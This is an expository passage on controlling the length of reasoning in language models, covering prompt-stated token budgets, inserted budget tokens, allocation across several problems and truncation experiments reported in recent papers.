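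If the budget is real and varies between questions, the model needs to know it. Stating it in the prompt has only a limited effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to keep its reasoning within three different budgets:

| Tokens requested | Average tokens used | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | +69% |
| 512 | 667 | +30% |
| 1,024 | 735 | −28% |

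The model's answers changed in length with the budget, but they stayed closer to the length it seemed to default to on these problems. A larger model in the same family showed the same pattern. Using fewer than 1,024 tokens isn't a failure if the model has finished. But 82.5% of its answers exceeded the 256-token budget, so that budget did not work as a deadline.

*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also found that a budget in the prompt doesn't reliably limit reasoning, and that forcing the reasoning to end gives more control. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens of reasoning and then levelled off, but one model did best with no reasoning.

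A number in the prompt gives the limit but not the time remaining, so the model has to keep count. *BudgetThinker* (2025) instead inserts special tokens as the model writes, to help it stay within its budget. It trains the model first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with a reward that accounts for length. Across the budgets tested, accuracy was 4.9% higher on average than with competing methods, and the model kept closer to its limits. The extra training may explain part of that gain.

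When several problems share a token budget, the model also has to divide its tokens among them. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on sets of three problems with 1,024 tokens per set, then tested it on sets of four and five. The model outscored a version without this final training, both at 1,024 tokens and at 1,536, a budget not used in training. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a schedule for one limit.

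Developers' reports of shorter answers mostly describe a gradual change during training. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, for example, the average answer length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 in the first 600 steps under the 8,000-token cap. Such a decline doesn't show that a trained model shortens its answer when it detects that a limit is near.

The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to teach an open model to stop reasoning at a fixed point. The developers cut long reasoning off at 20,000 tokens, added the marker that ends it, and trained the model on the result. Benchmark scores fell, so they chose 30,000 tokens for the final model. They also suspect that training on such long examples taught the model phrases that prolong its reasoning, such as "Alternatively". They experimented with training it only on the marker.
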